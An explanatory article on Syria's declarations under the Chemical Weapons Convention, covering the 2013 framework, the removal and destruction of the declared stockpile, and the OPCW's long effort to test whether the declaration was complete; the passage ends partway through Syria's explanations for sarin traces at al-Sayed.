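# Syria's chemical weapons declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention

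## The treaty, the 2013 deal and what a declaration must contain

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires its members to declare and destroy any they hold. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the Convention, and its international inspectors watch the destruction. Syria joined in September 2013, in the third year of its civil war, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and the plants that had produced them.

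In the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), a monthly report dated 24 May 2026, the Director-General confirmed that inspectors had verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria declared, and that the declared chemicals shipped out of the country in 2014 had also been destroyed. The same report says that a team had just found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, at sites that were not on Syria's list. After twelve years of work on the declaration, the OPCW still could not treat it as accurate and complete. Understanding how both findings can be true requires knowing what a declaration is and what inspectors do when they receive one.

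### What counts as a chemical weapon

Members of the Convention agree never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, make military preparations to use them, or help anyone else do these things. They also agree to destroy any chemical weapons and production facilities they already have.

These duties rest on a broad definition of a chemical weapon. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* includes any of three things, together or separately: a toxic chemical or a precursor (an ingredient for making one), a munition or device specifically designed to do harm by releasing such a chemical, and equipment specifically designed for use directly with such munitions. An empty bomb casing designed for the nerve agent sarin is therefore a chemical weapon, and so is sarin stored separately from it.

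Because modern industry could not run without toxic chemicals, the treaty does not count them as weapons if their holder intends them for a permitted purpose, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The permitted purposes are industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful uses, protection against chemical attack, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement, including riot control. The treaty bans toxic chemicals intended for any other purpose. The OPCW calls this rule the general purpose criterion. Its public explainer, *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, states that a chemical intended for use as a weapon is a chemical weapon whether or not it appears on any of the treaty's lists.

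The most relevant example for Syria is chlorine, a common industrial chemical that is on none of the lists. A waterworks can legally keep a cylinder of it. Chlorine is also a choking agent, which causes fluid to build up in the lungs if enough is inhaled. If soldiers store the same cylinder intending to drop it on a town, it becomes a chemical weapon and the state must declare it.

The 2013 deal seems to cover chlorine legally, although some accounts place it outside the deal. Chlorine is not on the lists, but the OPCW's governing council took the deal's definition of chemical weapons directly from the Convention, including the general rule. In July 2020 the council explicitly asked Syria to declare any chlorine it held for prohibited purposes. Inspectors cannot observe what an owner intends to do with chlorine, so they have to infer it from the quantity and circumstances. For example, chlorine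 in an air force depot needs more explanation than chlorine beside a reservoir.

### What a new member must declare

A state must submit its initial declaration within 30 days of the Convention entering into force for it. The OPCW's *Article III* requires the state to declare whether it owns or possesses any chemical weapons, or whether there are any in a place under its jurisdiction or control. If so, it must give their precise location, the total quantity and a detailed inventory.

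The state must also report chemical weapons that it has transferred or received since 1 January 1946. It must name every chemical weapons production facility that it has had since that date, and every laboratory or test site that it designed, built or used primarily to develop such weapons. The declaration must also include a general plan for destruction and the names of any riot control agents, such as tear gas, that the state holds. A state may leave out weapons that it buried on its territory before 1977 and has not dug up, and weapons that it dumped at sea before 1985.

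In the "detailed inventory", the state gives each chemical's scientific name, structural formula, total weight at each storage site and form of storage. For filled munitions, it adds the type, calibre, number of items and nominal weight of chemical in each. For chemicals in bulk, it adds the purity, if it knows it. For empty munitions, it lists the number, the volume each would hold and the chemical intended for them. Binary weapons keep two ingredients apart until they react to form the toxic agent. The state must declare both ingredients and calculate how many tonnes of agent the more important one would yield if all of it reacted. Inspectors can check nearly all of these details by counting, weighing and sampling.

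The Convention then sorts declared weapons into three categories:

- Category 1 covers weapons built on the chemicals in Schedule 1, the treaty's list of the most dangerous ones, with their parts and components. By the criteria that OPCW (2019) reprints, a chemical is a candidate for Schedule 1 if a state has developed, produced, stockpiled or used it as a weapon, or if it otherwise poses a high risk because of its potential for such use. Sarin and sulfur mustard are both on the list.
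- Category 2 covers weapons built on any other chemical, chlorine included.
- Category 3 covers unfilled munitions and devices, and equipment specifically designed for use with chemical weapons.

The same model of aerial bomb can thus fall into Category 1 when full of sarin, Category 2 when full of chlorine and Category 3 when empty. The categories are used to organise destruction, and each has its own deadlines and its own way of measuring quantity. Category 2 is measured by the weight of the chemicals, empty munitions by the volume they could hold, and equipment by the number of items.

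### Who declares, who checks and who decides

Only the state itself can write its declaration. According to the OPCW's summary, the Director-General repeated in a November 2025 letter to Council members that the Convention clearly separates the role of a declaring state from that of the OPCW's staff.

Those staff are the inspectors, the analysts and the Director-General who leads them, together called the Technical Secretariat (the Secretariat). They may not take instructions from any government. Once a state submits its declaration, it must give the Secretariat access to the declared weapons and may move them only to a destruction site. The inspectors check the declaration and raise any discrepancies with the state. If these talks cannot resolve doubts about compliance, the Secretariat must inform the Executive Council.

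The Executive Council has 41 member states, which serve two-year terms, with seats allocated by region. It can ask a state to correct a problem by a set date, and in grave and urgent cases it can go directly to the United Nations General Assembly and Security Council. The Conference of the States Parties, in which every treaty member has a vote, ranks above the Council and can take its own measures against a state that breaks the rules.

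The Council usually works by consensus. When consensus fails, a decision of substance needs two thirds of all its members, or 28 votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The Conference needs only two thirds of the members present and voting. The people who know most about a declaration have no vote on how to respond to it, and a well-documented doubt can remain before the Council without action until 28 governments are willing to act.

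### Accuracy and completeness

A declaration is accurate if everything it says is true, and complete if it includes everything the state must declare.

Suppose a trader gives an auditor an inventory of 400 drums of solvent in a warehouse by the docks. The auditor counts 400 drums there, opens a few and finds solvent. The inventory is accurate but incomplete, because the trader keeps another 200 drums in a second warehouse that it doesn't list. The auditor wouldn't discover this by recounting the drums at the docks, no matter how many times he did it.

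The Convention's routine inspections of declared chemical weapons start from the state's own list and cover the sites on it. Their purpose, as stated in the OPCW text, is to confirm by on-site inspection "the accuracy of the relevant declarations", and inspectors must check the quantity and identity of the chemicals and the types and numbers of munitions. That passage does not mention completeness. A state that omits a depot still breaches its duty to declare, and the Secretariat must pass on any doubts it cannot resolve. There are also ways to gain access to undeclared sites, though they are awkward to use.

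Accuracy is also easier to establish than completeness. Inspectors can confirm that a declaration is accurate by checking every item on a finite list. To confirm that it is complete, they would have to rule out undeclared items everywhere else in the country. One undeclared bomb would prove the declaration incomplete, while finding nothing at a hundred sites would make it only somewhat more likely to be complete.

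### How Syria came to join

Before 2013 Syria was not a party to the Convention, and for some time it denied having chemical weapons. It had, however, acceded in 1968 to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of poison gas in war.

On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying sarin struck Ghouta, a belt of suburbs around Damascus largely held by the opposition. Counts of the dead differ widely. A preliminary US government assessment put the toll at 1,429, including at least 426 children. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières reported 355 deaths among roughly 3,600 patients who reached three hospitals it supported. The charity's figure leaves out everyone who died before reaching one of those hospitals, but that alone does not show that the American total is right.

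A United Nations team concluded that chemical weapons had killed and injured civilians, including children, "on a relatively large scale", a phrase the OPCW's Council later quoted. The team made no finding on who was responsible. Outside experts thought its evidence pointed clearly to government forces, according to Al Arabiya's *U.N. Resolution orders destruction of Syria chemical weapons* (2013). Western governments blamed Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, and his government blamed the rebels.

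The United States and France prepared air strikes. On 9 September a journalist asked John Kerry, the US Secretary of State, whether anything could avert them. Kerry replied that Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but that Assad was not about to do so. Kerry's officials said he had been speaking rhetorically. Within hours the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, had proposed such a handover, and his Syrian counterpart had welcomed the proposal.

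On 12 September Syria told the UN Secretary-General that it intended to apply the Convention provisionally, before it legally took effect for the country. It deposited its instrument of accession on 14 September. The same day, after three days of talks in Geneva, Kerry and Lavrov announced a Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons. The United States and Russia had reached a "shared assessment" of what Syria held, which they estimated at about 1,000 tons of agent. They expected Syria to provide a "comprehensive listing" of agents, munitions and storage sites, according to the framework text quoted by Common Dreams (2013). Kerry stressed the deadline, which RFE/RL reported as "not in 30 days but in one week". American forces stayed in the region to keep up the pressure.

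The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Joint Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) argues confidently that Assad had little choice but to give up his chemical weapons, because they had become a liability he could not use and he could escape strikes only by eliminating them verifiably. This was a good argument for the weapons that foreign governments knew about. It is weaker for any they did not know about, because a hidden stock would bring on strikes only if somebody found it, and until then it would keep whatever military value it had. The shared U.S.-Russian assessment gave outsiders a figure to compare with Syria's list, but because that figure was estimated from abroad, a list of similar size could still be incomplete.

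On 27 September the Executive Council turned the framework into a decision that set dates. Horner's *Plan Set to Rid Syria of Chemical Arms* reports that the UN Security Council unanimously endorsed the plan a few hours later in resolution 2118, which made it binding on Syria. If Syria failed to comply, the Security Council would "impose measures under Chapter VII" of the UN Charter, which allows for sanctions and military force. This was less of a threat than it sounded, because the resolution named no particular measure and, as Lavrov pointed out, nothing in it was automatic. Any penalty would need a further vote, in which Russia, Assad's ally, had a veto.

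### The shortened timetable

The Convention's standard schedule could not have applied to Syria because it ended in 2007, before Syria joined. It gave original members ten years from the treaty's entry into force to destroy their Category 1 weapons, with 1 per cent due by the third year, 20 per cent by the fifth and 45 per cent by the seventh. A state that joins later must destroy its weapons "as soon as possible", in an order that the Executive Council sets. The Council could therefore choose Syria's deadlines. The OPCW's *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013), the text of the Council's decision, lists them.

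| Step | Convention's standard rule | Syria |
|---|---|---|
| First listing of weapons and sites | None before the declaration | Within a week of the framework; Syria submitted it on 19 September 2013 |
| Further details, with coordinates of sites | None before the declaration | Within 7 days of the decision (4 October) |
| Full initial declaration | 30 days after entry into force for the state (for Syria, 13 November) | 30 days after the decision (27 October) |
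| Start of inspections | Promptly after the declaration | By 1 October |
| Destruction of production, mixing and filling equipment | Within 10 years of the treaty's entry into force | By 1 November 2013 |
| Destruction of the weapons | Within 10 years for Category 1, 5 years for Categories 2 and 3 | First half of 2014 |

Inspections were to begin two weeks before the Convention entered into force for Syria on 14 October. This was possible because Syria had offered to apply the Convention provisionally, no member had objected, and the Council treated the treaty's provisions as having immediate effect. The Council also obliged Syria to let inspectors into any site in the country, required monthly reports from the Secretariat (the May 2026 report was the 152nd), and agreed to meet within 24 hours if the Director-General reported a delay. It recorded that the decision set no precedent.

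The 2013 deal shortened the time for destruction by far the most, from ten years to about nine months. It made the full declaration due only 17 days earlier. Haste is therefore a weaker excuse for gaps in Syria's declaration than the events of that September suggest. Every new member has to declare its whole programme in about a month, though few have to do it during a war. The Convention also provides a way to correct honest oversights. A state that discovers chemical weapons after its initial declaration must report, secure and destroy them, and that duty applied to Syria from the start.

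## Checking and destroying the declared stockpile, 2013 to 2016

Syria submitted its initial declaration on 23 October 2013, four days before the deadline. The declaration apparently filled 714 pages, most of them confidential, and outsiders know its contents mainly from the first monthly report by Ahmet Üzümcü, then the OPCW's Director-General. The figures for 2013 below come from *Syria's CW declaration*, a commentary on that report by the disarmament blog The Trench. The later figures include amendments that Syria made after inspectors had begun to question the declaration.

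### The declared inventory

| Item | October 2013 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Category 1 chemicals | About 1,000 tonnes, largely precursors for binary weapons | |
| Category 2 chemicals | About 290 tonnes | |
| All chemicals | About 1,290 tonnes | 1,328 tonnes |
| Category 3 (unfilled munitions) | About 1,230 | About 1,260 |
| Production facilities | 26 (18 fixed, 8 mobile filling units) | 27 |
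| Storage facilities | 12 | 12 |
| Other facilities, such as research and test sites | 3 | 7 |
| All facilities | 41, at 23 sites | 46, at 26 locations |

The exact tonnage appears in the OPCW's *Disposal of effluents from neutralised Syrian chemical weapons completed*, a statement of June 2015.

Most of the stockpile consisted of ingredients for chemical weapons. Syria also declared finished sulfur mustard, and Chemistry World's *Disposal of remaining weapon precursors in the US* mentions precursors to the nerve agents sarin and VX, as well as hydrogen fluoride, a corrosive industrial chemical.

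Syria reported two more cylinders that it said did not belong to it. In June 2014 inspectors sampled two items that Syria had declared as abandoned chemical weapons, apparently the same cylinders, and analysis showed they contained sarin. Syria did not list them as part of its own stockpile, and inspectors confirmed their destruction in May 2015.

The declared total was nearly a third above the usual public estimate of about 1,000 tonnes. Governments were less surprised because, according to The Trench, Syria had given its figures to the American and Russian negotiators in Geneva. The larger-than-expected total did not show that the declaration was complete, since estimates that could be 300 tonnes too low were unlikely to reveal an omission of that size.

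### Why the counts of sites differ

Syria's first disclosure, on 19 September 2013, listed 43 facilities. Syria had counted one production facility twice, and inspectors decided that it did not have to declare a storage facility they had found empty. That left 41 facilities at 23 sites. One site can hold several facilities, and Syria had clusters of them near Damascus and Homs.

Meanwhile, American newspapers reported that US intelligence knew of at least 45 sites. Defense One's *How Many Chemical Weapons Sites Does Syria Have?* (2013) reported that it was still unclear whether Syria had more than 23. The Trench argued that the two figures could be reconciled if Washington was counting facilities rather than sites. This was a reasonable guess, but similar totals could still refer to different places. Only comparing the two lists could have settled the question, and both stayed secret.

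The number of declared facilities later rose because Syria amended its declaration. The OPCW's *Accession of the Syrian Arab Republic to the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), a ten-year review, lists one production facility and four research and development facilities that Syria added. These five bring the original 41 to the 46 that the OPCW reported in July 2025, and presumably account for the three extra locations too. The added production facility was a plant at al-Maliha for making ricin, a highly poisonous toxin. Syria declared it in July 2014, when the area was outside government control.

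### Counting the stock and disabling the plants

After inspectors count the contents of a declared depot, they can attach agreed seals or markers. They then track the material until the state has destroyed it.

The OPCW and the United Nations established a Joint Mission in Syria on 16 October 2013. The OPCW handled the technical work, and the UN handled security, logistics and contacts with the government and the opposition. An advance team of 19 had arrived on 1 October. At Syria's request, some of the team helped Syrian officials prepare the declaration that the OPCW would then have to check.

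Ralf Trapp, a consultant whom the OPCW hired to review the mission, gives the fullest account of the methods in *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria* (2015). He explains that the immediate aim was to keep anyone from using the declared programme in the war. Syrian workers therefore began destroying equipment on 6 October, more than two weeks before the full declaration arrived. As inspectors watched, they cut equipment with torches and angle grinders, smashed some of it with heavy vehicles and filled some with concrete.

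By 31 October 2013, one day ahead of the deadline, Syria had disabled all its declared production, mixing and filling equipment. This made the plants unusable but left their buildings and tunnels standing. In January 2014 Robert Mikulak, the US ambassador to the OPCW, complained that the work was "reversible".

On 18 November Syria told the OPCW that it had destroyed all its empty munitions. Inspectors confirmed this for more than 60 per cent of them, according to Trapp's timeline, and finished checking the rest by the end of December.

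### Sites that inspectors could not reach

Inspectors had visited 21 of the 23 sites by the end of October, but fighting made the other two too dangerous to visit. According to Rappler's *Syria chemical arms production equipment destroyed*, the OPCW said Syria had declared both sites abandoned and had moved their contents to other declared sites, which inspectors visited.

To check Syria's account, the OPCW supplied a tamper-proof camera that recorded its GPS position, and Syrian personnel used it to film one of the two sites. On 7 November, based partly on those images, the OPCW confirmed that the site was dismantled and abandoned. Such a camera can prove where footage was shot, but its operator chooses what to film, so it would be a poor tool for finding something the operator wanted to hide. The evidence was probably good enough for this site, because Syria had described it as stripped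 and inspectors could examine its equipment elsewhere.

Trapp lists other substitutes for having inspectors on site. Inspectors normally stay throughout a destruction operation, but in some cases in Syria they relied on remote monitoring and recorded data, after carefully verifying that the data were authentic. They used satellite images to plan visits and to check information about a site. All the staff who went to Syria were volunteers, and the OPCW kept their number as low as it could.

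### From the depots to Latakia

Under the Convention, states are expected to destroy their own chemical weapons. Syria said it could not, and on 15 November 2013 the Executive Council decided that most of the chemicals would leave the country. Most governments the OPCW approached refused to take them. Under the plan that emerged in December, Syria would use equipment from Russia, the United States and China to pack the most dangerous chemicals at 12 storage sites and drive them to the port of Latakia, where Danish and Norwegian cargo ships would collect them.

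Inspectors oversaw packing and loading at the storage sites on 5 and 6 January 2014, and the first load reached Latakia on 7 January. At the port, inspectors screened a random selection of containers with a portable spectrometer, which identifies chemicals by how they scatter light. They postponed sampling and laboratory analysis until the chemicals were out of Syria. Until then, they had Syria's description of each container's contents and, for some containers, a spectrometer reading.

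To make up for this, the OPCW compared the records of the first inspection, the movement reports, the loading documents at Latakia, the unloading documents at the receiving port and the destruction records. If a container had gone missing on the road, the inspection and loading figures would not have matched. Trapp concludes with confidence that nobody diverted any of the material.

His review was not fully independent, since the OPCW paid for it and commented on the draft, and he writes that he lacked the time and resources to examine every technical method. The better reason to believe him is that Western governments and companies received most of the chemicals. Several of those governments wanted Assad gone and had no motive to credit Syria with handing over chemicals that never arrived.

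### Missed deadlines

| Step | Target | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling of production and filling equipment | 1 November 2013 | 31 October 2013 |
| Removal of the most dangerous chemicals | 31 December 2013 | 23 June 2014 |
| Removal of the other chemicals | 5 February 2014 | 23 June 2014 |
| Destruction of all chemicals | 30 June 2014 | 4 January 2016 |
| Disposal of liquid waste from destruction | 31 December 2014 | June 2015 |
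| Destruction of the last production facilities | June 2015, under a plan of late 2014 | 12 July 2018 |

Removal fell behind schedule at once. By the end of January 2014 Syria had shipped out only about 4 per cent of the most dangerous chemicals. Syria blamed the war for the delay and asked for armoured jackets for its shipping containers, electronic countermeasures and detectors for roadside bombs. Mikulak said these demands were "without merit" and showed a "bargaining mentality". The UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, also thought Syria already had what it needed to move the chemicals promptly.

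In February Syria proposed to finish removing its chemicals by the end of May, then by 13 April. OPCW planners thought 31 March was possible. About half of the chemicals due to leave had left by 27 March, and 92 per cent by 25 April, even though fighting had stopped the convoys until 4 April. Syria could evidently move a great deal in three weeks when the roads were open and it chose to. That supports the American suspicion that some of the winter's delay was deliberate, although Trapp's timeline attributes the stoppage before 4 April to the security situation.

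The remaining 8 per cent was in a single depot that Syria said it could not reach. By late May inspectors had confirmed that the other 11 storage sites were empty. After waiting for the rest of its cargo, the Norwegian ship *Taiko* sailed without it in early June. The twentieth and last delivery of chemicals reached Latakia on 22 and 23 June, and the Danish ship *Ark Futura* took it on board.

### Destruction at sea and abroad

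A week before the deadline for destroying the entire stockpile, Syria's declared chemicals had all left the country, but only 32 per cent of the declared total had been destroyed. The most dangerous chemicals went to the *Cape Ray*, an American cargo ship carrying a mobile neutralisation plant. In early July, the *Ark Futura* transferred its cargo of sulfur mustard and a main nerve-agent precursor to the *Cape Ray* in the Italian port of Gioia Tauro, while OPCW inspectors watched for any diversion.

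The *Cape Ray* then sailed into international waters in the Mediterranean. Its crew neutralised about 600 tonnes of chemicals by hydrolysis, which breaks them down with water, and finished on 18 August 2014. Inspectors stayed on board to verify the result and took samples, which the OPCW decided to keep in its laboratory for future reference.

Hydrolysis leaves a large amount of contaminated liquid. *Disposal of effluents from neutralised Syrian chemical weapons completed* reports that a German government plant at Munster treated about 335.5 tonnes of this liquid from the mustard, and that the company Ekokem received 5,463 tonnes from the precursor in Finland. The waste weighed nearly ten times as much as the original chemicals.

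Commercial plants destroyed the less dangerous chemicals. Ekokem and the American branch of Veolia, a waste company, won OPCW contracts in February 2014, and Britain paid for work at two British plants. Thirty countries and the European Union contributed money to the operation. One fund for destruction had received just over 50 million euros by September 2015.

When the Joint Mission closed on 30 September 2014, the OPCW had verified the destruction of 98 per cent of the declared chemical weapons. The remainder took another 15 months, largely because of hydrogen fluoride. Some of the cylinders holding it had corroded so badly that Veolia needed a new method to handle them safely. Veolia disposed of the last 75 cylinders in Texas, and the OPCW verified the disposal on 4 January 2016.

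### The 27 production facilities

By July 2014, 14 of the 27 facilities had been destroyed, including the eight mobile units. Besides the ricin plant, seven aircraft hangars and five underground structures remained. These hangars and structures no longer held working equipment, but new equipment could be installed in them. American, Russian and Syrian experts discussed for months how thoroughly Syria had to destroy them, and the Executive Council approved a plan on 24 July 2014.

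The OPCW's *First of 12 Chemical Weapon Production Facilities in Syria Destroyed* (2015) reports that Syrian contractors finished destroying the first underground structure on 31 January 2015, after a delay that Üzümcü attributed to "some technical reasons". By July inspectors had verified the destruction of all five. At four of them the OPCW also installed a remote monitoring system, linked by fibre-optic cable, to reveal any attempt to reopen the tunnels after the destruction work ended.

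Six of the seven hangars had been destroyed by October 2015, but fighting prevented access to the seventh. In December 2015, Trapp expected the work to end soon, but the OPCW could not confirm the destruction of all 27 facilities until 12 July 2018, two and a half years after it had confirmed the destruction of the last chemicals.

### What the OPCW certified

On 4 January 2016, according to the OPCW's 2023 account, the Secretariat confirmed the destruction of "100%" of the Category 1 and 2 weapons that Syria had declared. On 12 July 2018 it verified the destruction of "all 27" production facilities "declared by the Syrian Arab Republic". It had checked the empty munitions in 2013. The evidence for these findings about the declared items is strong, but the inspectors did not certify that Syria had no other chemical weapons.

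The word "declared" began to disappear from the OPCW-UN Joint Mission's statements before the work was finished. The mission's *Syria submits initial declaration and general plan for destruction* (27 October 2013) refers to "total and verified destruction of declared chemical weapons". When the mission closed in September 2014, it claimed to have overseen "the timely elimination of the Syrian chemical weapons programme". The deadline had passed three months earlier, 2 per cent of the declared weapons remained and 13 production facilities still awaited destruction. The mission partly acknowledged this by adding that the OPCW would continue to deal with the remaining weapons and facilities. Its claim described the result in nearly the same words as its original assignment.

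In a 2015 UK government press release, Foreign Office minister Tobias Ellwood announced that Britain had destroyed 200 tonnes of "the declared Syrian chemical stockpile". In the same sentence, he omitted the word "declared" when he called this part of an "extraordinary international effort to destroy Syria's chemical weapons programme". The second phrase covers everything Syria had, not only what it had listed.

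The announcements of January 2016 omitted the word "declared" mostly in their headlines. The OPCW titled its statement *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons Completed*, but the text refers to "all chemical weapons declared by the Syrian Arab Republic". The New Arab's *Syria's chemical weapon stash '100 percent destroyed'* and Fox News' *American firm destroys final remnants of Syria's chemical weapons arsenal* also omit the qualification from the headline but include it in the article. Üzümcü was more guarded. He said that the last disposal "closes an important chapter", and in the same sentence that the OPCW was still trying to clarify Syria's declaration and address the continuing use of toxic chemicals as weapons there.

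## Testing whether the declaration was complete, 2014 to 2024

When Üzümcü gave that guarded welcome in January 2016, some of his staff had been questioning Syria about its declaration for nearly two years. Western governments had at first been fairly satisfied with it. In testimony on openparliament.ca, a Canadian official said that Canada, its main partners and the OPCW had compared the declaration with intelligence and other information and assessed it as "pretty accurate", though they wanted more detail on some points.

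As the Secretariat reviewed what Syria had submitted, it found gaps and contradictions and raised them with the Syrian National Authority, the government office that dealt with the OPCW. Several members of the Executive Council voiced similar concerns in April 2014. On 11 April Üzümcü told the Council that he would send experts to Syria to establish whether the declaration was accurate and complete. This group became the Declaration Assessment Team and held its first round of consultations with Syrian officials that month.

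### How the team worked

The programme went back more than four decades and involved dozens of locations. The obvious way to check the declaration was against original paperwork, such as production logs and test reports. In many cases Syria said that the documents did not exist or that it could not obtain them.

The team and the Syrian authorities therefore agreed on other ways to generate evidence. The OPCW's undated web page *Declaration Assessment Team* lists 25 visits to Syria, more than 150 technical meetings with Syrian experts, more than 70 interviews, more than 40 site visits and more than 160 samples. The team also obtained over 100 documents.

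Suppose a state declares that a plant mixed only sarin. The team asks the plant's engineers what equipment they used and when, takes samples from the mixing vessels, and sends them to laboratories abroad. If the laboratories find traces of VX, the team asks the state why. The state may then amend its declaration or offer an innocent explanation that chemists can test. If the explanation fails, the team records an outstanding issue and continues to question the state about it.

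Interviews were probably the weakest part of the team's work. Syrian officials took part in all of its activities, including the interviews, and received copies of every recording and laboratory result. That made it hard for Syria to claim that inspectors had invented their evidence, but it also meant that no witness could speak in private. Reuters' *How Syria continued to gas its people as the world looked on* (2017) cites three unnamed sources who said that Syrian military officials had told witnesses to change their statements partway through interviews. The team also had little access to the people who had run the programme. In July 2016 Üzümcü reported that this limited access had kept the Secretariat from understanding the programme's full scope.

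### The material balance

One way to look for missing weapons is to draw up a material balance. Inspectors add up everything a state made or acquired, then subtract what it used, lost, destroyed or still holds:

Unexplained remainder = (made + acquired) − (used + lost + destroyed + still held)

Suppose a state made 100 tonnes of nerve agent and acquired none from abroad. Inspectors weigh 60 tonnes in its depots. The state says it used 25 tonnes in tests and burned 10 tonnes that had gone bad. These figures total 95 tonnes, leaving 5 unexplained. The gap might just be the result of careless bookkeeping at the plant.

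The 25 tonnes are a bigger problem. The state says it used them in tests, but if it has no records and inspectors can find no other evidence of the tests, the agent could still be in a bunker. If inspectors can confirm the burning from residue in the pit, they have verified 70 tonnes and 30 remain in doubt. A balance can come out at exactly zero even when inspectors have verified very little of it.

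The method also depends heavily on the production figure. If the state had made another 50 tonnes at a plant it never mentioned, the calculation would not include them.

Syria's figures for nerve agent and mustard raised the same difficulty as the 25 tonnes in the example. Its records showed that it had produced more of some chemicals than it had declared, according to *'Outstanding issues' fuel suspicion that Syria is hiding chemical weapons* (2020), an article on the Arab affairs website al-bab. Reuters reported that Syria told inspectors in 2014 and 2015 that it had used 15 tonnes of nerve agent and 70 tonnes of sulfur mustard for research. Two sources involved in the inspections said that research would need only a fraction of this. A more charitable reading is that "research" included firing filled munitions on test ranges, which would use far more than laboratory work. Syria later acknowledged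 using large quantities of precursors and munitions in tests, but the inspectors still had to establish how much.

### The 2,000 aerial bombs

Syria's aerial bombs are the clearest public case because Üzümcü discussed them on the record with Reuters in August 2017. He said Syria had declared 2,000 unfilled bombs and claimed to have converted them into conventional weapons, but "we couldn't see any sample of it". Syria said its forces had then either used the converted bombs or destroyed them.

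| | Syria's account | What inspectors could verify |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical bombs it once had | About 2,000 | About 2,000, on Syria's word |
| Converted, then used or destroyed | About 2,000 | None |
| Remainder | 0 | About 2,000 |

A single converted bomb would have shown that Syria knew how to convert one and had done so at least once. To account for all 2,000, the team would have needed workshop records, orders, or a large number of leftover parts. Al-bab reported that the inspectors also doubted the story because the conversion would hardly have been worth the effort and expense.

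Cost alone is a weak argument because an air force at war may want every casing it can get. But Syria produced nothing else to support its account.

The bombs do not seem to have been in the October 2013 inventory, which listed only about 1,230 unfilled munitions of all kinds, so Syria probably acknowledged them later. In its 2023 ten-year review, the OPCW gave no separate figure for the bombs. It said it could not fully verify the fate of "several thousands" of large-calibre chemical munitions, which is consistent with Üzümcü's number.

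Some physical evidence disappeared while the team was still working. Syria had agreed to keep the remains of certain destroyed munitions and production equipment for further study. Inspectors found them gone on a later visit, and a military official said he had sent them to a smelting company, which melted them down.

### What the amendments added

By September 2023 Syria had amended its declaration 17 times. Besides the ricin plant and the four research and development facilities, the OPCW lists several thousand munitions that Syria declared or otherwise acknowledged, details of weapons tests, and equipment that the team discovered at several sites and Syria then destroyed.

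Syria also admitted to working on more agents than the four it had first declared. According to the OPCW's *Conclusions on the Outcome of Consultations with the Syrian Arab Republic* (2016), a report by Üzümcü to the Council, Syria added a fifth after talks with the team. Samples then pointed to possible work on five others. Syria declared research on one of these but had not adequately explained the traces of the other four. By 2023 it had declared research and development on five agents missing from its original declaration.

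These amendments changed the declared stockpile only slightly, raising the total for chemicals by about 3 per cent and adding about 30 unfilled munitions. Most of the several thousand extra munitions must therefore have been ones that Syria said it no longer had. Such an amendment fills a gap in the programme's history but leaves inspectors with no munitions to count. Üzümcü similarly reported in 2016 that the Secretariat could not verify the explanations behind Syria's latest amendments.

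The amendments prove that the original declaration was incomplete, since Syria itself supplied the missing items. It is harder to tell whether it left them out deliberately. Officials preparing a declaration in a month, during a war, could have overlooked a test site, but they are much less likely to have forgotten several thousand munitions. In May 2015 Latvia's representative told the Council on behalf of the European Union that the discrepancies were "not trivial bookkeeping issues", as the Associated Press (2015) reported.

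### Counting the outstanding issues

| Date | Issues raised since 2014 | Resolved | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | At least 22 | At least 3 | 19 |
| End of 2021 | 24 | 4 | 20 |
| September 2023 | 24 | 4 | 20 |
| December 2024 | 26 | 7 | 19 |

The figures for 2020 and 2021 come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and those for 2023 from the OPCW. The last set comes from *Briefing to the Security Council* (Nakamitsu, 2024). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, regularly briefed the Council on Syria's chemical weapons.

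According to Üzümcü, the list of issues had grown steadily by July 2016. Syria and the team closed three issues in 2020 and another three between September 2023 and October 2024. That October, the United States (2024) complained to the Council that Syria had resolved only seven issues in ten years. Because new issues kept appearing, the number open in December 2024 was the same as four years earlier.

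The number of open issues is a poor guide to how much might be missing. In 2023 the Secretariat said that several issues needed only a minor step from Syria, such as submitting a document, while others required site visits and interviews. Closing three of the easier issues could leave the quantity of unexplained weapons almost unchanged.

The OPCW could not fully verify the fate of "several hundred metric tonnes" of agents and precursors, out of a declared total of about 1,300 tonnes. Syria said it had destroyed or used up large quantities before it joined the Convention, and much of this may be true. Nakamitsu also described potentially large quantities of agent whose production Syria had never declared. A material balance based on Syria's own production figures would not have included them.

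### The plant that Syria said it had never used

Syria declared one of its production facilities as a plant that had never made chemical weapons or filled munitions with them. In 2020, after reviewing everything it had gathered since 2014, the team concluded that "production and/or weaponisation of chemical warfare nerve agents" had taken place there, according to the Director-General's report of November 2020, which al-bab quotes. The "and/or" leaves open whether Syria's declared production total was correct. The total was probably too low if workers had made agent at the plant, but it might have been correct if they had only loaded munitions with agent from elsewhere.

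The Secretariat asked Syria to declare the exact types and quantities involved, but Syria had not done so by March 2021 (UN Geneva, 2021). According to the Daily Journal, Syria later repeated that nobody had ever produced or weaponised chemical agents at the plant, and the OPCW rejected the denial. Syria still had not made the declaration in February 2022, when Nakamitsu raised it again (Global Issues, *Syria*, 2022).

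The Director-General's report does not name the plant. al-bab points to two underground sites that the journalist Colum Lynch had described in *Foreign Policy* after seeing a confidential report by the team. At Hafir 1, on the outskirts of Damascus, samples showed sarin in equipment for mixing the agent and loading it into ballistic missiles. They also contained traces of VX precursors, which Syria had not at first acknowledged using there.

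The other site was al-Sayed, about 40 kilometres west of Homs. Syria said that it had meant to mix sarin and fill munitions there but had never finished the project. Soil samples nevertheless contained traces of sarin's main ingredients. Syrian officials offered three explanations over the following months:

- International sanctions had forced Syria to equip the site with parts from other plants, which were presumably already contaminated.
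- Trucks had carried traces in on their tyres while moving equipment out of reach of opposition fighters.
- A secret experiment about ten years earlier, intended to combine sarin and VX in one warhead, had failed and caused a large spill.

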